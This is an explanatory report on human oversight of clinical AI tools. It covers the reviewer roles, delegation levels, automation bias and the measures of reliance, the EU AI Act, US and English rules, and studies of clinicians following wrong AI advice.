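# Human Oversight of AI in Health Care: The Competence, Training and Working Conditions It Requires

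## What does overseeing an AI tool in health care consist of, and who does it?

Human oversight of AI in health care is the work people do to catch an AI tool's errors before they harm patients, and to correct, restrict or stop the tool when it goes wrong. Hospitals, clinics and insurers use AI to read scans, suggest diagnoses, draft notes and messages, and recommend decisions on claims, and they rely on people to check the results. European law requires this oversight for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a "deliberate human activity", which means an organisation has to appoint people to the job, train them and give them a place in its structure, rather than rely on whichever clinician happens to be in front of the screen.

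One worked example is a tool that looks for bleeding on CT scans of the head. It highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability of haemorrhage. Suppose it marks a small bright spot in the scan of a man who has fallen, and scores it as a probable bleed. Fresh blood looks bright on CT, but so does calcium, which many older people have harmlessly in the brain. The radiologist has to decide whether to accept the finding. Accepting a false finding may lead to treatment the man does not need, and rejecting a true one delays his treatment.

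Before the scan arrives, she needs to know which bleeds the tool finds reliably, which patients its developer tested it on, and how often it raises false alarms. She then examines the case herself, using the patient's history, which the tool may not have had. She has to form her own reading to notice any conflict with the tool's. If the two conflict, she decides which reading is right. If she decides the tool is wrong, she overrides it and changes the report. She then reports the error to people who can find out whether colleagues have met the same one.

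Gaube and colleagues reduce this to a loop of four activities (monitor, assess risk, decide, intervene) and list what each depends on. The relevant information has to be available, and the person overseeing the tool has to detect it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and enough time to do so. The list is useful because different gaps need different remedies. Training may improve interpretation, but it won't help a reviewer who lacks the time to look or the permission to change the output. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

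### The people who do the work

The radiologist is both the tool's user and a reviewer, someone who checks a single AI output before or after it takes effect. Gaube and colleagues treat these as two roles that one person can hold. While she reads the scan with the tool's help, she also guards the patient against the tool's mistakes.

When an AI tool drafts a reply to a patient's message, a physician or nurse opens the draft, edits it and sends it. The reviewer has to check the text against the patient's record rather than examine an image, and a fluent draft that leaves out a warning looks much like a complete one. TechTarget's *What do patients think of AI in patient portal messages?* reports that the volume of patient messages grew by 153% between 2020 and 2025, and describes reviewing every draft before sending it as best practice. It also notes that drafts can add to clinicians' mental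 load when they differ from what the clinician would have written and need rewriting.

An insurer's reviewer works from a file, usually without meeting the patient. The review is often for prior authorisation, in which an insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports that the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy in 2026 opposing the use of AI in place of physician review in coverage decisions. In the AMA's 2025 survey, 61% of physicians said that insurers' growing reliance on AI in this area alarmed them. The AMA represents the doctors whose requests insurers turn down, and its survey did not measure how often insurers' reviewers miss AI errors.

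Some systems talk to patients directly, and the person who oversees them watches from a distance. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried out AMIE, a Google system that takes a patient's history by text chat and suggests possible diagnoses. A hundred patients of a Boston primary care clinic used it before an urgent care appointment. A board-certified internist followed each chat live over a shared screen, unseen by the patient, with instructions to break in on any of four grounds:

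- immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else;
- significant distress in the patient because of the exchange with the AI;
- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement;
- the patient's own request to stop.

Straight after each chat, the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any errors. None of the seven supervisors had to stop a chat, but this is limited reassurance. Zero stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of around 3 in 100, and the study excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints. It also assigned a physician to every conversation, which would be hard to sustain in a clinic that wanted the system to save physicians' time.

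Reviewers see one case at a time, but some faults only show up across many. An organisation's monitoring team looks for these faults by following the AI system's performance across cases. In the head CT example, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns in the missed bleeds and false alarms, a radiology governance committee can limit the tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it for particular uses and report the fault to the vendor. Gaube and colleagues add a compliance layer, in which a hospital officer enforces regulations and contracts. All of these people depend in part on what reviewers tell them. If a radiologist corrects the tool without reporting it, she protects her own patient but the safety officer doesn't learn about the error.

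### How the task changes when the AI may act

So far a person has mostly stood between the AI's output and the patient. AMIE's supervisors did not, quite: they could stop a chat, but they approved none of its messages in advance. Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, offers a way to place such arrangements, a five-level scale that appeared in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2026. A level belongs to a particular task and action within a particular workflow. The same software can therefore sit at one level when it suggests a diagnosis and at another when it sends a reminder. The level depends mainly on whether the AI has the authority to carry out the action, and on whether a human has authorised it for the case at hand. Liu's levels, each with an illustrative example and the human work it implies, are these:

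| Level | Illustrative example | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | A summary of a kidney patient's laboratory results over several years | Reads it and checks it against the record where it matters |
| A1, advisory decision support | The head CT tool that marks a probable bleed | Forms a judgement, then accepts or overrides the advice |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | A set of hospital orders, ready to go, that waits for a signature | Authorises or rejects each set before release |
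| A3, bounded delegated action | Insulin-dose instructions that go straight to the patient, within limits | Sets the limits, watches for exceptions, takes over |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | A hypothetical system that runs a patient's heart-failure treatment for months and adjusts it as the illness changes | Sets the goals, follows the whole course, withdraws the AI's authority when necessary |

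*AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a hospital physician's opinion piece in Hindustan Times, describes UpDoc, a marketed counterpart to the A3 example. UpDoc, which US regulators cleared in 2025, gives insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians set its targets and limits, and it may withhold advice or send the patient to seek help.

Liu calls the line between A1 and A2 the action-enablement boundary. From A2 upwards, the AI prepares something that can be carried out with one click. Liu requires the human authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case, and "informed" is the most important of these. If a physician signs forty prepared orders without reading them, the arrangement is nominally A2 but in practice close to A3, without the preset limits that A3 would require. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field,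 also distinguishes drafting an order set from placing an order. It argues that oversight is most meaningful when it comes before a high-consequence or irreversible action, and least meaningful when it is a nominal final check.

The delegation boundary, between A2 and A3, changes the job more. Up to A2, a person sees every case before anything happens, but from A3 on, the AI may act on cases that nobody has looked at. A diagram by AMIA, the American professional body for medical informatics, uses the common terms for these arrangements. A human in the loop approves before the AI acts, a human on the loop supervises and intervenes if needed, and when the human is out of the loop, nobody reviews the decision. AMIE's supervisors were on the loop. Physicians and nurses interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* drew much the same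 line without prompting. They expected to move from consulting tools to delegating parts of a workflow, and then to need ways to monitor what they had delegated.

Someone has to decide what to delegate to the AI. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* proposes explicit thresholds, based on the clinical consequences of an error, to determine which actions run automatically, which need a clinician's confirmation and which are escalated. Spotting a missing blood test, for example, could run automatically. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the patients instead, so that the AI acts alone on some cases and supports the clinician on the others. The sorting then also needs oversight, because no reviewer sees a patient whom the AI wrongly handles alone.

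Towards A4, the hard part of oversight is taking over from the AI. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* lets the AI's authority be reduced in steps while the system runs, from delegated execution to restricted execution, then recommendation only, then human control. A takeover needs a designated reviewer who accepts the case within a set time, a timestamped record of what the AI has done, and a backup if nobody confirms. A clinician must therefore be on call who can understand, at short notice, a long series of treatment decisions they did not make.

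Like the previous scheme, *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* puts the critical step where advice turns into delegated execution. Neither scheme comes with evidence that two hospitals would assign the same tool to the same level, and both call for testing. The AMA's non-binding framework of October 2026, for AI that performs clinical functions, has no fixed levels. It covers what the AI does, what evidence supports it, what it may do under whose oversight, and who answers for the outcome. As Kallur summarises it in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, accountability should follow each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. On that rule, a supervisor who cannot stop a system should not be blamed for what it does.

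### Errors and reliance

Research on oversight uses a few terms that overlap and are easily confused. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Automation complacency is poor checking of an automated system, especially one that is usually right. Both can lead to an error of commission, in which a person acts on wrong automated advice, or an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. A radiologist commits an error of commission if she reports a bleed because an AI tool marked a speck of calcium. She commits an error of omission if she misses a real bleed because the tool marked nothing, which is hard to guard against because nothing on the screen prompts her to look again.

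Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. Both terms describe what happened, whatever the cause. For example, a radiologist can follow wrong advice after a careful look because the scan is ambiguous, which is over-reliance without automation bias. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) also distinguishes reliance from trust, which is an attitude. A person may distrust a tool and still have to use it. The paper adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and to act accordingly.

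Two measures quantify how appropriately people rely on AI. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. Both measures exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start because, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains, agreement doesn't clearly indicate reliance.

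Three imaginary radiologists each read the same 100 scans, write down an answer, and then see the AI's. Each radiologist's first answer and the AI's are both right on 70 scans and both wrong on 6. Only the AI is right on 16, and only the radiologist is right on 8. Each radiologist is therefore right on 78% of the scans unaided, and the AI alone is right on 86%.

| Radiologist | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final accuracy |
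|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs each disagreement | 12 of 16 (75%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 88% |
| Always adopts the AI's answer | 16 of 16 (100%) | 0 of 8 (0%) | 86% |
| Never changes her answer | 0 of 16 (0%) | 8 of 8 (100%) | 78% |

The radiologist who weighs each disagreement with the AI and the one who always defers to it differ by only two points in accuracy. They differ greatly as safeguards, because the one who always defers catches none of the AI's errors, and her accuracy falls if the tool's does.

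*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first unaided and then with a language model's answer and its sources in view. Physicians switched to the right answer in 110 of the 171 decisions where only the AI had been right (64.3%), and kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 where only they had been right (64.6%). If they had simply deferred to the AI, the second figure would have been close to zero, so they could distinguish good advice from bad to some extent. They still gave up a correct answer about one time in three when the AI wrongly contradicted it.

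Both measures require a record of what the person thought before seeing the AI's output, so a hospital whose software shows the output at once cannot calculate them. There is also little research on clinicians. Of the 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices.

### Two tests of success

A good reliance score does not show whether the oversight was worthwhile. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to judge that. Oversight may count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if together they do at least as well as the person unaided. The radiologist who weighs each disagreement passes both tests, since her 88% exceeds both the AI's 86% and her own unaided 78%. Her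 colleague who always adopts the AI's answer only ties with the AI, so she passes only the second test. The one who never changes her mind also passes only the second test, because she matches her unaided score by definition, even though the tool has done nothing for her patients.

The dermatology study had a similar result. Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with the tool, but the counts that Chanda and colleagues give imply that the tool's own answers were right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. On these exam-style questions, physicians with the tool therefore did about five percentage points worse than the tool would have done alone.

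Schlicker and colleagues found the opposite combination in an experiment on heart sounds with a tool that grew steadily less reliable. When the tool was right 90% of the time, physicians using it were right 81.45% of the time, less often than the AI alone. Once its accuracy dropped to 60% and below, they beat the AI but did worse than physicians without it. In the last stage, the tool was always wrong and the physicians scored 58.33%. That formally counts as a success against the AI alone, but guessing between the two possible answers would score 50% on average.

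The right comparison for judging how well a clinician and an AI tool work together depends on what the organisation would otherwise do. If a hospital could responsibly run the tool without review, it needs to know whether reviewers improve on the tool's results. If its clinicians would otherwise work alone, it needs to know whether the tool makes their performance worse. Clinicians can easily outperform a bad tool, and can easily stay above their unaided performance with a good one. The most demanding goal Gaube and colleagues describe is synergy, in which the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone.

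Both tests, at least as Schlicker and colleagues apply them, give every error equal weight. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by the severity of harm as well as its likelihood, which could reverse the conclusion in the head CT case. A radiologist whose overrides catch dangerous bleeds that the tool missed, but add a larger number of false alarms, would score below the tool on accuracy and might still save a patient's life.

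## What do laws and regulators require of the people who oversee?

The European Union regulates the oversight of medical AI mainly through the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force in August 2024. The Act divides duties between a tool's provider, the company that develops and sells it, and its deployer, the person or organisation that uses it under its own authority. For the head CT tool, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A doctor in a one-person practice is also a deployer, so she has an organisation's duties as well as the task of reviewing the tool's output. The United States has no general AI statute and relies on medical-device law and state rules about who may make clinical decisions. England requires health organisations to appoint a clinician who is responsible for the safety of their software.

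### The manufacturer's duties and the hospital's

Article 14 binds the manufacturer. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires a design that people can oversee effectively while the system is in use. Those who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
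- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- halt the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

The manufacturer has to make these things possible only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a tool that suggests a diagnosis needs less than one that changes a drug dose. The manufacturer may build a safeguard into the product or specify one for the hospital to carry out. For example, it could write in the instructions for use that radiologists should record their own reading before they open the tool's. The hospital would then have to arrange the work that way, because Article 26 obliges deployers to follow those instructions.

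The European Commission's *Article 26* states that hospitals, as deployers, must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the Omnibus, the package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, did not change this sentence.

The Act defines none of those four words. It does not require a medical licence, a course of a given length or a limit on cases per hour. It also omits time, which Gaube and colleagues count among the conditions of oversight. A court could read "support" to include enough time to look at the scan, but a hospital could equally read it as a phone number for the vendor's help desk. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, which makes a strict reading harder. The Act is more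 specific about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work, but the Act has no similar rule for a diagnosis.

Some of the hospital's other duties fall to its monitoring team. The hospital must monitor the system and, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, suspend it and inform the manufacturer and the authorities without undue delay. Someone on staff therefore needs the power to switch the system off. The hospital must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them.

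These requirements apply only to high-risk systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale, as it usually does for software that informs a diagnosis. Annex III separately lists other high-risk uses, including triage of emergency patients, and risk assessment and pricing in health insurance. A tool that only drafts replies to patients' messages often falls into neither category, and the nurse who checks its drafts is then not entitled to training or authority under Article 26.

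The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 state that human involvement "has no effect" on whether an AI system is classified as high-risk, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems* reasons that a human reviewer does not change the system's intended purpose. Oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, so a manufacturer can't use it as grounds for exemption.

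### Automation bias as a legal duty

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires the manufacturer to enable overseers to stay aware of the bias. Their main criticism is that this duty falls on the wrong party, or at least that the hospital should share it. The manufacturer controls the interface and the instructions, but not how tired the radiologist is, how many scans are waiting or what training she has had. Psychological research has linked all of these to automation bias, and the hospital controls most of them, yet Article 26 does not mention the bias.

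Laux and Ruschemeier would close the gap by interpreting the "necessary" competence and training in Article 26(2) to include awareness of automation bias. They argue that lawmakers thought the bias important enough to name in the article on oversight. Under this reading, a hospital would have to act on the causes of automation bias within its control. They call the reading possible and plausible, but no court has to accept it.

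Laux and Ruschemeier also expect some manufacturers to treat a line in the manual warning users not to over-rely on the tool as enough to meet the duty. They disagree because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, and nobody can know whether a warning is effective without checking how it affects the people who read it. A manufacturer anxious to comply could also attach so many caveats to every output that clinicians start rejecting correct advice. The Act mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, which can also harm patients.

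Enforcement would be difficult even on the stricter reading. Awareness is a state of mind, and one wrong decision rarely proves bias, since careful reviewers make mistakes too. Showing a pattern requires many decisions and some knowledge of the right answers. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the only workable method for now. An expert could examine what the hospital told its reviewers about the bias and check time stamps for signs of inattention. A log showing that a radiologist repeatedly accepted findings within two seconds would be good evidence, provided the system records when she opened each case.

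European insurers must also comply with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the lender's decision rested decisively on the score, rather than relying on the bank employee's formal role. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation can satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22. On that reasoning, a physician's signature on a refusal of cover would not take the decision outside Article 22 if the AI's recommendation had in effect determined it.

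### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, chiefly because the technical standards and national authorities that companies need were not ready in time.

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | In application since 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
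| Oversight duties for the uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight duties for AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance for older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* (2026) applies the August 2028 date to most AI-enabled medical devices. Many tools will be exempt even after that. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The exemption covers operators in general, including deployers, so a private hospital that buys an unchanged 2027 model of the head CT tool in 2029 would have no duty under Article 26(2) towards the radiologists who use it. A hospital that counts as a public authority would have until August 2030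 to comply. Software changes often, so the exemption may not last long for any one product, but manufacturers now have a reason to avoid redesigns that would end it.

Until those dates, the Act's requirement for staff ability is Article 4, which the Omnibus weakened. AI literacy means the skills, knowledge and understanding to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks, according to the definition reproduced in *AI literacy* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network regulator. The earlier wording, in the European Commission's *Article 4*, required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and the new text states that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual.

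The European Union explains in the regulation's preamble that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms in particular. That reasoning is fair for a dental practice that uses an AI scheduling assistant, but a hospital might now comply by offering an optional webinar, even if the radiologist on the night shift doesn't attend. The change does not lower the standard for high-risk systems, because Article 26(2) still requires the people who oversee them to have the necessary competence, and a measure that merely supports learning can't establish that they do. However, Article 26(2) will not bind hospitals that use AI devices until 2028, so until then they have only the weaker duty.

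### Will medical devices stay under the Act?

The Commission proposed a larger change for medical devices in December 2025. Its proposal to reform device law, COM(2025) 1023, would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws, as the full title in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) indicates. It would move the two device regulations from Section A of that list to Section B. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, and the relevant requirements have to come through the product's own legislation. Article 26(2) would then no longer directly impose duties on hospitals for AI devices.

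In the separate Omnibus negotiations, Parliament and Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026 that treated devices more cautiously. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) reports that the agreement fully exempted machinery from direct application of the Act but gave medical devices a more limited mechanism for removing overlaps. The final regulation likewise moved only machinery to Section B and kept medical devices in Section A.

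For devices, a new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, by 2 August 2027. These acts will specify where AI Act requirements can be limited because device law already protects people at least as well. The Commission can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. These include Article 14, so it could relax the manufacturer's oversight duties for some devices. As the law stands, it cannot use this procedure to limit the hospital's duty to appoint competent overseers, which is in Article 26.

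The December proposal could still change that. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the device reform, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both the AI Act and device law, and to have the Commission write rules for AI devices through delegated acts. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight of high-risk devices. That suggests the hospital's duties would remain in some form, but the position is only one stage in the negotiation, and the wording of any such rules is unsettled.

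Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) notes that the proposal would also lower the risk class of some software. If a diagnostic tool fell into a class that needs no outside assessment, it would no longer be high-risk under the AI Act's product route. The duty to train its overseers would also end, even though the tool would make the same errors as before.

### The United States: independent review and a licence

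American federal law addresses the reviewer indirectly, through its rules on which software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some decision-support software from device regulation. To qualify, the software must support a health professional's decisions and let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the maker does not intend the professional to "rely primarily" on the software in diagnosing or treating a patient. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so the head CT tool is a device even if it explains its findings well. A program that reads a patient's chart, suggests an antibiotic and displays the guideline behind the suggestion might be exempt.

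Whether software qualifies for the exemption depends on the software itself and what its maker intends. The exemption does not require physicians to review anything, and a hospital does not violate it if its doctors accept every suggestion unread. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, does not examine qualifying software before sale, on the ground that a professional can judge each recommendation. The physician's review therefore matters more than it would for a device, but nobody has to show that physicians do it well.

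The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency applies the test. It links automation bias to urgency, because someone who must act at once has little time to weigh other information. The FDA therefore treats software for time-critical decisions as a device. Software that warns that a patient is about to deteriorate would normally be regulated. For exempt software, the agency recommends a plain-language description of the intended patients, the method, the data behind it and the clinical validation, as well as any gaps in the information about the particular patient.

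The FDA guidance treats time as a condition of independent review, which the text of the EU's Article 26(2) does not. But it uses time only to sort software into categories. An antibiotic program may be exempt because prescribing is not usually an emergency, even if the physician using it has only forty seconds to decide. In the 2026 revision, the FDA also relaxed an earlier position and said it does not intend to enforce device requirements against certain software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The guidance does not bind companies or courts.

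State laws set more direct requirements for the people who oversee AI. California's SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, covers health plans and insurers that use AI to judge whether care is medically necessary. The AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity; only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues in the case, may do so. That person has to consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. On this wording, an orthopaedic surgeon should not decide a dispute about chemotherapy. The law requires clinical competence, but it does not require the reviewer to know how the AI tool works or where it fails.

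Under Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, an insurer's medical director must individually review a claim or prior authorisation before the insurer refuses it on grounds of medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. That wording sensibly covers both an AI tool and a junior colleague's note, since a reviewer can defer to either. Like California, Arizona sets no minimum time for the review, and some insurers' physicians have approved denials very quickly.

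Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person. The law does not reserve any decision for a clinician, though it is sometimes grouped with laws that do. Clinics and hospitals may leave the disclaimer out if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. The law does not define an adequate review, so a physician's glance at the draft may be enough to remove the warning to the patient.

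### England's clinical safety officer

England sets firmer entry requirements for clinical safety officers, who do a different job from reviewers. Two information standards for health software, under section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012, require such an officer. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their products, so the company and the hospital each need one. Other parts of the United Kingdom make their own arrangements.

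In the 2018 versions of both standards, the officer must be a suitably qualified and experienced clinician, such as a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, with current professional registration. This excludes software engineers who have no clinical registration. The officer must also know how to manage risk in clinical settings. NHS England offers courses for this, but the standards do not specify a number of training hours.

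The work is to identify how the software could harm patients before it does. For the head CT tool, a hospital's officer would record hazards such as a missed bleed or a radiologist who trusts the tool too much, judge how likely and how serious each is, and check that the hospital has addressed it. The officer then approves the safety case, the written argument that the product is safe enough to use. This work does not involve reading individual scans, and the standards put no comparable requirements on the radiologists who do. The standards also predate the spread of language models in clinics and contain no specific test of AI knowledge. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, so the requirements may change.

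### Who defines "necessary competence"?

The rules differ in which of the reviewer's needs they address.

| Rule | Licence | Training | Authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | None specified | "Necessary" training, undefined | Required, undefined | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | None specified | Measures to support AI literacy, no set level | Not covered | Not mentioned |
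| US decision-support exemption | Software must serve health professionals | None | Not covered | Urgent decisions fall outside, under FDA guidance |
| California SB 1120 | Physician or other competent licensed professional | None on AI | Only this person may refuse care as unnecessary | No minimum |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Insurer's medical director | None on AI | Must judge independently | No minimum |
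| England, DCB0160 | Registered clinician | Clinical risk management | Approves the safety case | No minimum |

The American state laws measure competence by clinical licence. A licence is easy to check and gives a regulator someone to discipline, but it certifies that a person can practise medicine, which is a different skill from noticing when a usually reliable tool has gone wrong. The EU's approach fits the task better because the necessary competence can differ between a head CT tool and an insulin-dosing system, but each hospital has to work out what that competence is. None of the rules sets a minimum time for a review. Most also treat training as something an organisation provides, without requiring proof that it worked, although the evidence does not support relying on training alone.

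The Commission may provide more detail, because the Omnibus requires it to write guidelines on applying Article 26, alongside those already due on the manufacturer's requirements. The Article 26 guidelines are the obvious place to specify what competence and support a hospital's overseers need. The amending regulation sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for separate guidelines on how the AI Act fits with product law, but no new deadline for the Article 26 guidelines. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must also recommend common objectives for AI literacy. The European Union suggests in the preamble that the Commission and member states could draw on a general framework of digital skills for citizens and another for school pupils, though neither would be much help to a radiology department in understanding false positives on head CT.

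Technical standards are another possibility. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards that support the AI Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the duty keeps pace with the evidence. A standard could contain a checklist of known causes of automation bias and their remedies. They suggest that the "gold standard" would be to test each oversight arrangement for this bias, but doubt that European lawmakers or standards bodies would impose the cost on every high-risk system. A hospital could voluntarily run a modest version of the test by placing some cases with known AI errors among a reviewer's ordinary work and counting how many she catches. A checklist would cost less, but completing it would not show a department how many errors its reviewers catch.

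## How often do clinicians follow wrong AI advice?

Researchers measure over-reliance by giving clinicians cases with known answers, adding wrong AI advice to some of them, and recording the clinicians' decisions. The resulting rates range from under 2% to more than 50%. Some of this variation reflects real differences between clinicians, tasks and tools, but much of it depends on what the researchers compared and which cases they counted.

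### Three comparisons

If an AI tool marks a speck of calcium as a bleed and a radiologist then reports a bleed, she may have followed the tool or made the same mistake on her own. To distinguish the two, researchers can compare her results when the advice is wrong with her results when it is correct, her results without advice, or her earlier answer to the same case.

One dataset allows all three comparisons. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 images of skin lesions. For each image, a dermatologist moved a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malign", then saw the AI's rating and could move the slider again. The researchers told participants that the AI was about 80% accurate, and they made its rating wrong for 5 of the 24 images.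 The dermatologists made 5,352 decisions, 1,115 of them with wrong advice. The researchers counted answers near the middle of the scale as wrong.

The counts that Küper and colleagues published give four different answers to the question of how often wrong advice misled the dermatologists:

| Measure | Counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final errors under wrong advice, against final errors under correct advice | 625 of 1,115 against 1,251 of 4,237 | 56.1% against 29.5%, a gap of 26.5 points |
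| Final errors under wrong advice, against unaided errors on the same images | 625 of 1,115 against 546 of 1,115 | 56.1% against 49.0%, a rise of 7.1 points |
| Correct first answers given up after wrong advice | 82 of 569 | 14.4% |
| The same 82 answers as a share of all decisions | 82 of 5,352 | 1.5% |

The 26.5-point gap in error rates between images with wrong advice and images with correct advice is the largest figure because it includes more than the harm from wrong advice. Before they saw any advice, the dermatologists were wrong on 49.0% of the images that the AI would get wrong and 32.7% of the others. The researchers had picked the five images for wrong advice at random, but these happened to be harder. This difference in difficulty accounts for 16.3 points of the gap. Wrong advice added 7.1 points, and correct advice added the remaining 3.1 by reducing errors on the other images.

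Comparing with unaided answers accounts for the difference in difficulty and shows how many extra errors wrong advice caused. Comparing with each person's earlier answer shows how often people gave up a correct answer when the AI contradicted it, while relative self-reliance is the share they kept. The dermatologists kept 85.6% of these answers and gave up 14.4%.

The 1.5% is so low mainly because dermatologists could be misled in only a minority of decisions, those where the AI was wrong and their own first answer was right. The AI was wrong in 20.8% of decisions. Dermatologists had first been right in 51.0% of those, and they gave up their correct answer in 14.4% of the cases where they had one. Multiplying the three rates gives 1.5%. A tool with fewer errors would lower this rate even if its users were just as easily misled.

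These dermatologists rarely changed their answers to match the AI, whether its advice was right or wrong. They took only 139 of 1,384 opportunities to correct a mistake by following the AI, a relative AI reliance of 10.0%, and missed the other 1,245. Wrong advice led them to abandon 82 correct answers. Their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%, while the AI alone was right on 79.2% of the images. Under-reliance was therefore a far bigger problem than over-reliance for this group, at least when every error counts the same.

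### Two earlier experiments

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) compared how clinicians performed with correct and incorrect advice. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases with advice already on the screen, which was accurate for six cases and inaccurate for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

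Radiologists did 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians did 38% better. Labelling the advice as a colleague's or a machine's made no significant difference to accuracy. Physicians were about as likely to go wrong with bad advice under either label, so part of what researchers call automation bias may be a more general readiness to agree with advice.

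In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, 28% of the radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received inaccurate advice, and another 28% gave the right one both times. Among the other physicians, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. Gaube and colleagues described the people who were always wrong as susceptible, but two cases are too few to establish a trait. Radiologists were therefore wrong on about half of the cases with inaccurate advice. If every radiologist had an even chance of error on each case, about 25% would have been wrong twice and 25% right twice, which is close to the actual results.

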